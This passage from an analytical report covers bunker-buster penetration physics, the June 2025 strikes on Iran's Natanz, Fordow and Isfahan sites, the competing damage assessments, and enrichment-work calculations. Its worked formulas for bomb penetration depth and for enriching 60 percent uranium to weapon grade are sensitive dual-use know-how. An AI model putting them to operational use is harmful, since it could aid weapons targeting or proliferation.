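| Weak rock | 1.3 | 14 m | 8 m |
| Broken rock | 2 to 4 | 21 to 43 m | 13 to 25 m |
| Silty clay | 8 | 86 m | 50 m |

The National Research Council calculated depths for a smaller bomb with nearly the same weight per unit of cross-section and got similar results: 7.5 metres in medium-strength rock, 12.8 in weak rock and 79 in silty clay. Reaching the widely quoted 60 metres at 500 metres a second requires an S of about 5.6, which Young assigns to sand, gravel or very stiff, dry clay. The 60-metre figure is therefore believable for earth but roughly seven times too high for good rock. The 18 metres claimed for reinforced concrete is also nearly double what the equation gives.

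The GBU-57 would go only about 13 percent deeper than the GBU-28, an older bomb that the United States hastily built in 1991 to attack a bunker near Baghdad. The GBU-28 was made from a surplus gun barrel, 3.9 metres long and 36 centimetres wide, and Gsponer calculates its weight at about 2,300 kilograms. The GBU-57 weighs six times as much but is more than twice as wide, so it has only a fifth more weight per square metre of cross-section. If the published dimensions are right, most of the extra weight went into carrying more explosive.

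### The limit set by the case

A bomb's depth rises almost in proportion to its speed, and a rocket could drive it into the ground faster than gravity does. But the pressure on the nose rises with the square of the speed. Gsponer sets that pressure equal to the strength of the steel, about 1,000 megapascals, which gives a top speed of some 880 metres a second in rock. *Low-Yield Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (Nelson, 2002) gives a similar limit of about one kilometre a second for the hardest steels, above which the missile destroys itself.

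Nelson concluded that no missile can go more than about four times its own length into reinforced concrete, which would be 25 metres for one as long as the GBU-57. Gsponer's formula also accounts for density, and it gives about 14 metres for the GBU-57, which is only a little over half as dense as solid steel. Gsponer thinks better materials could increase the depths already achieved by at most about half. He sketched a penetrator that could probably get through 30 metres of concrete. It would be nearly eight metres long and 36 centimetres wide, made mostly of a tungsten alloy, and lighter than the GBU-57. But he meant it to carry a nuclear warhead, and a tube that narrow would have room for very little conventional explosive.

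### What changes the answer

Some rock is much easier to penetrate than other rock. Young calculates S for rock as 2.7 × (f × Q)^−0.3, where f is the strength of an uncracked sample in megapascals and Q rates the rock from 0.1 to 1, with higher scores for fewer cracks. Halving the strength adds about 23 percent to the depth. Going from massive rock to highly fractured rock of the same strength increases the depth by more than half.

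Cracks can also hinder the attacker. Young warned that they may affect a bomb's survival and direction even more than its depth, and his equation assumes that the case stays whole and travels roughly straight. Sloping layers or a hard seam can push the bomb sideways and bend or break it. The National Research Council calls uniform rock rare and reports penetrators going up to 50 percent deeper than predicted, which would raise the 8 metres in the table to as much as 12. An attacker who cannot drill samples has to guess how the rock will affect the bomb.

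Reinforced concrete of ordinary strength resists about as well as medium rock. In Young's formula, doubling the concrete's strength cuts the depth a bomb reaches by a fifth, and raising its steel content from 1 to 2 percent by volume cuts the depth by a tenth. Concrete mainly helps where the natural cover is soil, because a metre of concrete stops a bomb about as well as nine metres of silty clay. The eight metres of cover over the halls at Natanz were well within the GBU-57's reach if they were mostly soil, and in the better case were within its reach even if they were all concrete.

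Several bombs dropped on one point can go deeper than one, because each breaks up rock for the next, but the gain shrinks quickly. In Young's equation, a GBU-57 at the higher speed stops after 21 to 43 metres of broken rock, so once the rubble is that deep, the next bomb no longer reaches solid rock. Explosions near the surface throw some of the rubble out, but this gets harder as the hole deepens. On these figures, repeated hits alone would probably not have got through 80 metres of good rock, which helps to explain why American planners aimed at Fordow's ventilation shafts.

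An attacker may not need to collapse the hall. Vibration breaks centrifuge rotors, so a shock too weak to crack the walls could still wreck a running cascade. The GBU-57 therefore probably threatens centrifuges at a greater distance than the two to four metres estimated for tunnels. Defenders can reduce the shock with flexible mounts under the machines and walls built in layers of different density. For a 340-kiloton nuclear weapon, Gsponer estimates that such measures could reduce the distance at which a buried structure fails from about 100 metres to 30.

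### Depth and nuclear weapons

The National Research Council's 2005 study found that many of the most important buried targets were beyond the reach of conventional penetrators and that only nuclear weapons could threaten them. Enough rock protects a site even against nuclear weapons. A nuclear penetrator gets most of the benefit of burial within three metres, because at that depth the ground already absorbs most of the shock. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons*, a 10-kiloton weapon exploded one metre down does as much underground damage as 200 kilotons at the surface. At five metres, the equivalent rises only to 320 kilotons.

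Beyond a few metres, an attacker has to use a larger explosion. The National Research Council calculated that a 300-kiloton nuclear penetrator could destroy targets down to about 200 metres with high probability, and a one-megaton weapon down to about 300. These depths increase with the cube root of explosive power, so an attacker needs eight times the power to destroy a target twice as deep. Precise weapons of under 10 kilotons could reach targets down to 85 metres, close to the lower estimates for Fordow. *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a news release on the study, gives 250 metres as the typical depth of most underground facilities.

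A 300-kiloton weapon could not reliably destroy a site at that depth, though a one-megaton weapon could. The study also assumed that the attacker would find the target and that the weapon would arrive and work, and it called these assumptions unrealistic.

The other obstacle is fallout. Nelson calculated that a one-kiloton explosion must be about 90 metres down in a sealed hole for the ground to contain it. No penetrator gets near that depth in rock or concrete. One might in soft clay, but it would leave an open shaft through which radioactive material could escape. The National Research Council estimated that an attack near a city could cause from thousands to more than a million casualties. *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* reports that such weapons could kill a million people or more in heavily populated areas. The United States is nevertheless developing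 a new nuclear bunker buster. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, reports that a Senate draft bill sets aside $77 million for a bomb called the B94, which may be that weapon.

### A small stock and a lighter successor

The United States has few GBU-57s. GlyphSignal reports a stock of "at least 20" in November 2015, and American bombers dropped 14 in June 2025. The Air Force may have bought more in between. InternetUA reports that Boeing has since won a contract worth over $100 million to replace the bombs, and that officials called the purchase critically necessary and said switching suppliers would cause unacceptable delays. Only the B-2 stealth bomber can carry the GBU-57 in combat, and the Air Force has about twenty B-2s. The B-52 has dropped the bomb in tests but would need modification to use it in war.

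The steel cases are another bottleneck. Only two companies, ELLWOOD National Forge and Superior Forge & Steel, make them for the Air Force, according to Shephard's *US Air Force seeks additional suppliers of bunker bomb warheads*. In June 2026 the Air Force was planning up to four contracts to expand production for the GBU-57 and its successor, the GBU-76 Next Generation Penetrator.

Air Force Times' *US Air Force awards contract to prototype next gen bunker buster bomb* (2025) reports that Applied Research Associates has a two-year contract to design and prototype a successor to the GBU-57, working with Boeing. The new bomb will weigh up to 22,000 pounds (10,000 kilograms), according to Defense Daily's *Two-Year Effort to Design, Build, Test USAF Next Generation Penetrator Prototypes*. In Young's equation, a 10,000-kilogram bomb about 69 centimetres wide would go as deep as the heavier GBU-57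 at the same speed. A narrower one would go deeper but have less room for explosive.

The Pentagon is also looking for ways to do more damage without penetrating deeper. *Pentagon looks to reinvent the bunker-buster bomb* (Peck, 2026) describes research into manipulating shock waves instead of building ever larger bombs. Demand for such weapons is growing because, as *Bunker Busters* (Park, 2026) explains for CSIS, America's adversaries have responded to its precision weapons by burying more of their activities. One example is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, whose depth and reinforced entrances could limit even the largest American penetrators, according to analysts interviewed for *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* (Al-Batati, 2026).

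## What did the June 2025 strikes hit, and how did they disable each site?

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on the night of 22 June. They hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, three workshops that made centrifuges, several weapons-research sites and an unfinished reactor. Israel also killed at least ten nuclear scientists. An underground plant still needs electricity, air, entrances, supplies and staff, and most of the damage to Iran's buried halls came through these. Natanz, with about eight metres of cover, is the only site where bombs clearly broke through the roof.

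### How Israel opened the sky

Israel had been attacking Iran's best air defences since 2024, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) judges that their failure in June had been developing for over a year. In November 2024 Israeli intelligence and air force officials drew up a list of equipment and people to attack, according to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, reports that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, then smuggled explosives, drone parts and guided missiles into Iran.

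The first aircraft attacked at about 3 a.m. Israeli time on 13 June. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* reports that about 200 fighters used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets. The strikes killed Iran's three most senior military officers, the head of its missile and drone force, and that force's air defence commander. Meanwhile, drones and missiles hidden inside Iran hit air defence batteries at short range. According to CSIS, a long-range battery can fire at an approaching aircraft but is helpless against a swarm of drones launched nearby. Because Iran ran its air defences centrally, the commanders' deaths probably paralysed the surviving units.

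On 14 June Israel claimed air superiority from western Iran to Tehran, according to FDD (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Israel lost no manned aircraft in the war. One Israeli navigator claimed that Iran never fired a surface-to-air missile, though a single airman is unlikely to have known that. With Iran's air defences gone, Israel could strike the same target repeatedly, and it hit Isfahan and several sites around Tehran more than once. The table lists the main attacks on the nuclear programme, Iran's reply and the ceasefire.

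| June 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Israel bombs Natanz, including its power supply, and four buildings at Isfahan |
| 14 to 18 | Israel bombs centrifuge workshops at Karaj and Tehran and weapons-research sites near the capital |
| 19 | Israel bombs the unfinished reactor at Arak |
| 20 to 21 | Israel bombs Isfahan again, including a centrifuge workshop |
| 22 | The United States attacks Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan |
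| 23 | Israel bombs access roads and an entrance at Fordow; Iran fires missiles at a US air base in Qatar |
| 24 | A ceasefire takes effect |

### The American raid, Iran's reply and the ceasefire

General Dan Caine described the American raid a few hours after it ended, in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Seven B-2 bombers flew east from the United States for 18 hours with little radio contact, while other bombers flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. Fighters swept ahead of the B-2s and fired at air defence sites. The first bombs fell on Fordow at about 2.10 a.m. Iranian time, and the raid was over by 2.35. An American submarine also launched more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan, timed to strike last so that the explosions would not give the bombers away.

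Six of the B-2s dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow, and the seventh dropped two on Natanz. The operation involved more than 125 aircraft and about 75 guided weapons. Iran's fighters did not take off, and Caine knew of no shots fired at the force.

The deception probably mattered less than the previous nine days of Israeli bombing. Caine acknowledged that the Americans had taken advantage of Israel's work in choosing their approach. The decoys could hide the time and direction of the attack, but Iran clearly expected one on its underground sites. Satellite images from 20 June show workers filling the tunnel entrances at Isfahan with soil, according to Albright and Faragasso, who also cite reports of the same work at Fordow a day later.

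Iran retaliated on the evening of 23 June by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. American commanders had seen signs that morning that an attack was coming and had moved most people off the base. About 44 soldiers stayed to operate two batteries of Patriot interceptor missiles, and Qatari crews fired alongside them. Caine called it probably the largest Patriot engagement in American history. He did not say how many missiles Iran fired, and he acknowledged reports that something had got through.

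President Trump announced a ceasefire the same day, and it took effect on the morning of 24 June. Iran fired several more missiles after the deadline. Israel bombed a radar site near Tehran in response and then stopped at Trump's request. By about then the war had killed more than 600 people in Iran, by its health ministry's count, and 28 in Israel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*.

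### Natanz: power first, then the roof

In the first hours of the war, Israeli aircraft destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, where Iran made some of its 60 percent enriched uranium. They also cut off the site's electricity by destroying a substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the back-up generators (Grossi 2025, *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*).

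Israel destroyed the generators as well as the main power supply, recreating the conditions of the 2021 blackout, when centrifuges slowed down without control. Grossi told the BBC on 16 June that the sudden loss of power had "in great probability" severely damaged the machines, if not destroyed them (BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025)). At the time, he believed no bomb had hit the underground halls.

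The IAEA soon revised this after further study of satellite images. Its *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) reported signs of direct hits on the halls. Albright and Faragasso found two or three small craters above the halls in an image from 14 June, like those a narrow penetrating bomb would leave. Israel's heaviest penetrator, the GBU-28, can go through about 6.7 metres of reinforced concrete or 30 metres of earth, according to FPRI. If the cover at Natanz was mostly soil, even a smaller bomb could have reached the halls.

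The two American GBU-57s followed nine days later. Albright and Faragasso saw one hole and suggested that both bombs had gone through it. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) identified two impact holes, which matches the number of bombs the Pentagon reported.

Nobody outside Iran can say how much damage each of these attacks caused. The evidence that the power cut damaged centrifuges is good but indirect, since it relies on their known fragility and on what happened in 2021. A power cut harms only spinning centrifuges, and in May 82 of the main plant's 101 cascades were enriching. If the other 19 were not spinning, the cut may have spared them. Penetrating bombs could wreck idle machines too. Albright and Faragasso write that Israeli officials were unsure how well their penetrators had worked, which may explain why the United States used two of its few GBU-57s on a plant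 that was already badly damaged.

The attack also contaminated the plant. Grossi reported that uranium hexafluoride, the gas in the centrifuges, may have escaped inside the plant, along with the toxic compounds it forms on contact with water. He considered the chemicals more dangerous than the radiation, and thought protective equipment such as respirators could manage the radiation risk. Such contamination makes repairs slower and more dangerous but doesn't prevent them. Radiation outside the site did not rise.

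Neither country appears to have bombed the new complex inside Pickaxe Mountain, next to the plant. Albright and Faragasso saw no damage there.

### Fordow: bombs down the air shafts

Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow's halls, and it seems not to have attacked the underground plant until after the Americans did. The day after the war began, an Iranian news agency quoted an official reporting limited damage at the site, but Grossi had seen none.

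At a second briefing, on 26 June, Caine described how American planners had studied Fordow since 2009 (transcript in CNN, 2025). The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that specialises in deeply buried targets, assigned an officer to the site that year, and a colleague soon joined him. For more than 15 years they followed its geology, building materials, ventilation and electrical systems, and every piece of equipment that went in or out. They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the plant, and they worked with industry to develop the GBU-57.

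The American planners aimed at two ventilation shafts. In the days before the raid, Iran tried to block the shafts with concrete, and the planners allowed for the size of the caps. Six bombs went to each shaft. The first was to break the cap, the next four were to fall down the main shaft and explode inside the plant, and the sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. Each bomb had its own impact angle, heading and fuse delay.

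According to CNN's *Pentagon Press Briefing; News on Iran Strikes* (2025), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that five bombs went down the hole. Caine's count of four is more reliable because he explained what each bomb was for.

The bombs entered through an open shaft, so they did not have to dig through 80 metres or more of rock, which repeated hits probably could not have done. According to Caine, most of the destruction came from blast and overpressure (a sudden, violent rise in air pressure) tearing through the open tunnels. This is plausible because a tunnel confines a blast that would weaken quickly in the open. Albright and Faragasso likewise expected the long walls of the cascade hall to channel the blast from one end to the other.

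Some outside analysts disagree with Caine about one of the two targets at Fordow. They overlaid satellite images with building plans that Israel had seized and found two clusters of three holes. One cluster is at the ventilation shaft. The other is across the ridge, directly above the south end of the cascade hall, where Iran built a small structure in late 2009 and then covered it with earth. Caine called both targets ventilation shafts, but the analysts could not identify the structure's purpose. Both accounts could be right if the structure was the top of a second shaft, and the planners had far better intelligence than outside analysts. If it did not lead down to the hall, the six bombs there would have had to get through solid rock and would probably have done little damage below.

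Caine had good evidence that the bombs worked as intended. Crews released them at the right speed, they hit their aim points, and pilots further back saw them explode. His account of the damage inside came from modelling and tests, because there was no camera in the plant, and he left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. Brett McGurk, a former American official and CNN analyst, described three levels of assessment, in which analysts first examine images of the site, then establish whether the weapons worked, and finally use every available source to judge what they achieved. He said Caine's briefing had reached the second level.

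IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council on 22 June that nobody could assess the damage underground. Inspectors had still not returned to the sites by September, so the IAEA wrote only that it expected "very significant damage".

On 23 June Israel bombed Fordow's access roads and one of its tunnel entrances, and destroyed an entrance building. The Israeli military said it aimed to keep Iranian forces from reaching the plant. But within a week, at least two new paths led to the craters over the shafts and vehicles were on the access roads, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 29, 2025* (2025).

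### Isfahan: surface plants and tunnel doors

Most of Isfahan's important buildings stood above ground, so Israel and the United States could destroy them with ordinary weapons once the air defences were gone. Israel's first attack damaged four buildings, including a uranium conversion plant and an unfinished line for turning enriched uranium into metal. Its second attack hit six more buildings and the centrifuge workshop. American Tomahawk missiles then severely damaged the main conversion plant. FPRI counts more than 20 damaged or destroyed structures in all.

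Albright and Faragasso expect the loss of the metal line to delay any attempt to build a bomb, because Iran would need to build a new line in secret. The loss of the conversion plant had a slower effect, because Iran could no longer make centrifuge gas there but still had its existing stock.

Caine told senators in a closed briefing that the United States had not used GBU-57s on the tunnels north of these buildings because the site was so deep that the bombs would probably not have worked. Bertrand and Cohen reported this in *US did not use bunker-buster bombs on one of Iran's nuclear sites* (CNN), based on three people who heard him and a fourth who learned of it afterwards. American officials believed that the tunnels held nearly 60 percent of Iran's enriched uranium.

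The attackers settled for hitting the tunnel entrances. Analysts disagree about how many of the four they closed. FPRI finds that at least two were hit, while Albright and Faragasso thought that all four had collapsed. In September the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) reported that three entrances had been destroyed, along with the tunnels' ventilation equipment. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) confirmed only that the strikes had hit entrances.

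The exact number matters little, because Iran had already begun filling the entrances with soil, which protected the tunnels from blast and raiders but also kept Iranian workers out. Jeffrey Lewis, a weapons expert at the Middlebury Institute, told CNN that satellite images showed at least one entrance clear by the morning of 27 June, five days after the American strike.

Closing an entrance therefore works only as long as the attacker can stop people from digging it out. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) reports that Israeli aircraft struck mobile launchers and tunnel entrances at Iran's underground missile bases, trapping the remaining missiles inside. They also bombed engineering equipment that had come to restore launch sites. A missile is useless until it leaves its tunnel, so blocking the exit for even a few days helped the attacker a great deal during the war, whereas enriched uranium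 can be left underground for months. In the 2026 war the attackers struck entrances again at Natanz, where the IAEA confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant, The Jerusalem Post reported.

### Workshops, laboratories and scientists

Iran had recovered from Stuxnet and the 2021 blackout by installing new centrifuges, so in June 2025 Israel also attacked the workshops that made them. It destroyed two buildings at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made centrifuge parts, and hit a building at the Tehran Research Center where Iran made and tested rotors for advanced models. It also attacked a workshop at Isfahan, where Iran had moved equipment after a 2021 drone attack on Karaj. Iran had later repaired Karaj, so Israel had to bomb both sites.

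Satellite images show the Karaj complex almost completely destroyed. The evidence of destruction is much weaker for the Isfahan workshop, which Albright and Faragasso could not find in the images and thought might be in the tunnels. They also point out that Iran had centrifuges it had not yet installed, though nobody outside Iran knows how many.

Other attacks targeted the work of turning enriched uranium into a weapon. Israel struck the Tehran headquarters of SPND, the organisation that succeeded the Amad Plan, on three separate nights. It also destroyed buildings at Sanjarian, where Amad engineers had tested explosive systems designed to set off a nuclear bomb. At Arak, it broke open the dome of a heavy-water reactor that could have produced plutonium, the other material used in nuclear weapons. The reactor had never run and held no nuclear material.

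Israel named nine nuclear scientists it had killed in its opening strikes, and CFR later counted at least ten dead. The dead included Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and three academics from Shahid Beheshti University. FPRI reports that another strike killed a senior scientist in northern Iran early on 24 June, just before the ceasefire.

The deaths are well documented, but their effect on the programme is harder to judge. Albright and Faragasso believe the killings disrupted Iran's ability to build a weapon in the short term. Elliott Abrams, a CFR fellow, thought the loss could be a huge problem if Israel had killed the people with the most knowledge and experience, but he did not believe killings could end the programme. His view fits the programme's age and size, since Iran had been building and repairing centrifuges for more than twenty years and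 far more than ten people shared that experience.

### How the damage got in

At Fordow and Isfahan, the Americans attacked openings that the sites could not do without. No bomb is known to have broken through the mountain over Fordow, and the Americans did not try to break through the one at Isfahan. At Natanz, Israel bombed both the power supply and the roof, and it is uncertain which did more harm.

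These methods differ in the resources they require and in how long the damage lasts. Cutting the power took ordinary bombs on surface buildings. At most kinds of plant this would have caused only functional damage, but at Natanz it probably ruined the machines, because centrifuges cannot stop safely without power. The attack through Fordow's shafts took 15 years of study and twelve of the largest conventional bombs. Blocking tunnels took few resources and was easy to undo.

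| Site | Protection | Route of attack | Kind of damage | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | About 8 m of cover | Power supply; penetrating bombs through the roof | Probably broken centrifuges; contamination | Good for the power loss and impacts; indirect for the machines |
| Natanz, above-ground pilot plant | Air defences only | Direct bombing | Destroyed | Strong: satellite images |
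| Fordow | Probably 80 to 100 m of rock | Ventilation shafts; later roads and an entrance | Probably severe blast damage inside | Good for the impacts; modelling for the interior |
| Isfahan, surface plants | Air defences only | Direct bombing and cruise missiles | More than 20 structures damaged or destroyed | Strong: satellite images |
| Isfahan, tunnels | Too deep for the GBU-57, by Caine's account | Entrances and ventilation equipment | Access blocked, partly reopened within days | Good for the entrances; none for the interior |
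| Centrifuge workshops | Air defences, some dispersal | Direct bombing | Lost capacity to replace machines | Strong for Karaj, weaker for Isfahan |
| Scientists | Not public | Targeted killing | Lost expertise | Strong for the deaths, weak for the effect |

The evidence of damage is weakest for Fordow, the deepest site. The attackers could see wrecked buildings in satellite images, but the rock that protected Fordow's halls also hid any damage to them. IAEA inspectors had last been inside Fordow on 10 June, three days before the war began. By September they had returned to only one Iranian nuclear facility, the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not hit.

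## How much was destroyed, and what survived?

The June 2025 strikes stopped enrichment at all three of Iran's working plants and probably broke most of the centrifuges in them, but they probably did not destroy the uranium that Iran had already enriched close to weapon grade. Estimates of the setback ran from a few months to many years. The people making these estimates were often measuring different things, and none had been inside the plants.

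### The rival assessments

On the night of the American raid, President Trump announced that it had "completely and totally obliterated" the sites. The White House's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) collected supporting statements, including one from Israel's Atomic Energy Commission that the strike had left Fordow "inoperable". General Caine more cautiously described "extremely severe damage and destruction". According to PolitiFact, military experts widely thought Caine's wording more plausible and Trump's premature.

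The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, issued a much lower estimate on 23 June. CNN, citing seven people briefed on the estimate, reported that the strikes had not destroyed the core of the programme and had probably set it back by months. CFR gives the estimated delay as less than six months. Fortune (2025) cites two people who said the three sites were significantly damaged but not totally destroyed.

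The DIA based its estimate on an early damage assessment by US Central Command and marked its conclusions "low confidence", according to Gulf News' *What we know about the damage done to Iran's nuclear program* (2025). The White House's *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025) used that label to dismiss the estimate and pointed to the weight of the bombs. Caution was fair, because analysts had little more than satellite images a day after the raid, but Trump had even less evidence when he made his claim. The weight of the bombs does not establish how much was destroyed either. Even the largest penetrator cannot get through the rock over Fordow, so the damage there depended on what happened inside the ventilation shafts.

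Two later American estimates were longer. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said on 25 June that new intelligence showed several key facilities had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. On 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, put the setback at one to two years, probably closer to two. In mid-July NBC News reported another American assessment, which found that the strikes had largely destroyed Fordow but not the other two sites, where Iran could resume enrichment within several months if it chose to.

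Israel's Atomic Energy Commission believed the strikes had set back Iran's ability to make a weapon by "many years". Israeli officials did not explain how they reached this estimate.

The Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images and the IAEA's published records. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the institute counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants. Two months later its analysts Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, judged that Iran could neither enrich uranium "in any significant manner" nor make centrifuges in large numbers. They did not estimate the setback in months or years.

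The IAEA did not give a setback either. It described the damage plant by plant and left the interior of each one open.

An Iranian government spokesperson said in June that Fordow had "not suffered any irreversible damage". By November, however, officials were saying that Iran had stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

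| Who | When | Finding | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump and the White House | 21 to 25 June 2025 | Sites "obliterated" | Hits on target, power of the bombs | Ordered the strikes |
| DIA | 23 June | Setback of months | Early damage assessment; low confidence | None obvious; the leakers' motives are unknown |
| CIA director | 25 June | Years to rebuild key sites | Undisclosed intelligence | Served the president who ordered the strikes |
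| Israel | Late June | Setback of many years | Not disclosed | Began the war |
| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | One to two years | Internal intelligence estimates | Spoke for the department that carried out the strikes |
| Assessment reported by NBC | Mid-July | Only Fordow largely destroyed | Classified | The leakers' motives are unknown |
| IAEA | September | Very significant or extensive damage to the enrichment plants | Satellite images, earlier inspections | Wants its access back |
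| Institute for Science and International Security | September and November | No significant enrichment possible | Satellite images, IAEA data | Campaigns for tighter control of Iran's programme |

### Why the estimates differ

A statement about how badly the strikes hurt Iran may refer to its machines, its sites or the time it would need to make a bomb. An attack can badly damage the machines and sites but have a much smaller effect on that time. In *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran*, Grajewski (2025) similarly distinguishes damaging infrastructure from eliminating a capability, arguing that bombs can destroy equipment but not knowledge or material that a government has already dispersed.

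The evidence is strongest for the centrifuges. Grajewski estimates that the power cut at Natanz probably disabled 15,000 of them, close to the roughly 14,300 that were spinning (82 cascades of 174 machines). Later images suggest that the plant stopped working. Albright and colleagues found that by early September 2025 Iran had spread at least 19 cooling units around the Natanz complex, apparently to protect them from another attack, and that the units were still there in November. The halls could not have enriched uranium without them. Four days after the American raid on Fordow, Grossi said its centrifuges were no longer working, and Iran would have to rebuild the ventilation system before it could use the plant again.

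The Institute's figure of nearly 22,000 centrifuges destroyed is an upper limit, because it counts every machine installed before the war as lost, including those in cascades that were idle when the power failed. It also leaves out machines Iran had built but not installed, and the IAEA has given up hope of working out how many Iran made. A few hundred machines in a warehouse would hardly change the percentage destroyed, but they could greatly shorten the time Iran would need to make a bomb.

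Estimates that restoring the sites would take years are reasonable. Grajewski thinks Iran is unlikely to reopen Natanz or Fordow and would probably have to build new plants. Rebuilding the conversion plant at Isfahan, which made the gas for the centrifuges, would require imported equipment now under sanctions. In November 2025 Albright and colleagues saw no repairs to the main buildings at Natanz or to the surface plants at Isfahan. That is hard to reconcile with the assessment reported by NBC that enrichment at these sites could restart within months. But the lack of repairs does not refute that assessment, because Iran may have chosen not to rebuild where Israel could bomb again.

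The damage is least certain at the Isfahan tunnel complex. Albright and colleagues write that the damage inside "could be severe" if the Tomahawk missiles carried newer warheads that penetrate further and spread more blast. The Pentagon did not answer their questions about which warheads it had used.

The time Iran would need to build a bomb depends on the best equipment it has left and on what it decides to do with it. Grajewski expected that careful rebuilding would take several years, but thought that, with the same damage, a rushed effort to make a weapon might succeed within months. Published accounts of the DIA's estimate refer to a setback to the "program" without making clear whether the agency meant rebuilding or making a weapon, so its "months" and Israel's "years" may contradict each other less than the political argument suggested.

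The significance of a setback also depends on how close Iran was to having weapon-grade uranium before the strikes. In May 2025, the DIA estimated that Iran could probably produce enough for a bomb in less than a week. A delay of several months would be many times longer than that, but it would still leave Iran within a year of having enough.

### The work stored in the uranium

Iran was so close to weapons-grade uranium because it had a stock enriched to 60 percent. The value function from the separative work unit (SWU) formula, V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)], can be used to calculate how much of the enrichment work Iran had left.

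| Material | x | V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Waste from the first step | 0.003 | 5.771 |
| Natural uranium | 0.00711 | 4.869 |
| Waste from the last step | 0.20 | 0.832 |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 0.60 | 0.081 |
| Weapon-grade uranium | 0.90 | 1.758 |

Take the last step first. To make one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from 60 percent uranium, with waste at 20 percent, an operator needs

(0.90 − 0.20) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 1.75 kilograms of feed,

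and has 0.75 kilograms of waste left over. The work is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed:

1 × 1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081 ≈ 2.2 SWU.

Making the feed, 1.75 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, takes about 254 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves about 252 kilograms of waste at 0.3 percent. By the same formula, this step requires about 219 SWU of enrichment work. The whole route from natural uranium to one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium therefore takes about 222 SWU, and the last step accounts for only 1 percent of it.

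This is 29 SWU more than the 193 SWU needed if the waste is at 0.3 percent throughout. The extra work is stored in the 0.75 kilograms of 20 percent uranium left over, which Iran could enrich again.

The IAEA counts about 28 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. Making that much from Iran's 60 percent stock would take about 49 kilograms of feed and 62 separative work units (SWU), compared with about 5,400 SWU starting from natural uranium.

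A small plant could quickly enrich enough of Iran's 60 percent stock for a bomb. At 5 SWU a year each, a cautious figure for modern machines, 100 advanced centrifuges would need about six and a half weeks to produce one bomb's worth from that stock, but almost eleven years from natural uranium. The Arms Control Association similarly estimates that about 100 advanced machines could produce one bomb's worth from the stock within weeks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. A plant of that size might need about 50 square metres and 20 kilowatts, if its space and power per machine matched published estimates for 1,000-machine plants.

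Even one cascade of 174 IR-1s, Iran's oldest and weakest centrifuge model, would finish the enrichment in a little over four months at 1 SWU per machine per year.

Bringing the whole stock to weapon-grade would take only about 560 SWU, compared with the roughly 55,000 SWU already done to enrich it. At 1 SWU a year each, 22,000 centrifuges would need two and a half years to repeat that work, though many of Iran's machines were faster, so the true figure would be lower. Destroying centrifuges does not undo the enrichment they have already done, so a small surviving plant could matter more than the loss of thousands of machines, as long as Iran could get at the uranium.

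In practice Iran would take longer, because the calculation ignores the time needed to install and test a cascade, fill it with gas and bring it to a steady state. A hundred machines are also fewer than Iran normally uses in a cascade, and might have to process the gas more than once. Iran would then have to turn the enriched gas into metal, and Israel destroyed the line at Isfahan that could do this. But Grajewski describes the chemistry as relatively simple and thinks Iran could rebuild such a line at the same time as its enrichment plants.

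Israel also killed some of the scientists who might have done the work. CSIS cites an Israeli ambassador's count of at least 14 senior scientists, which is higher than earlier tallies, and argues that their practical experience is hard to replace from manuals. Even so, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, told reporters in 2026 that Iran could probably make a bomb in less than a year, taking surviving equipment into account.

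Iran could also build a crude nuclear device without enriching its uranium beyond 60 percent, according to CSIS, though the device would be too large for a missile. The CSIS analysts think Iran is unlikely to do this because such a device would be a poor deterrent. Building one would still require uranium metal.

### Where is the uranium?

The size of Iran's enriched uranium stock just before the war is well established. The IAEA's June 2026 report puts it at 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, including 9,040.5 kilograms in the form of centrifuge gas.

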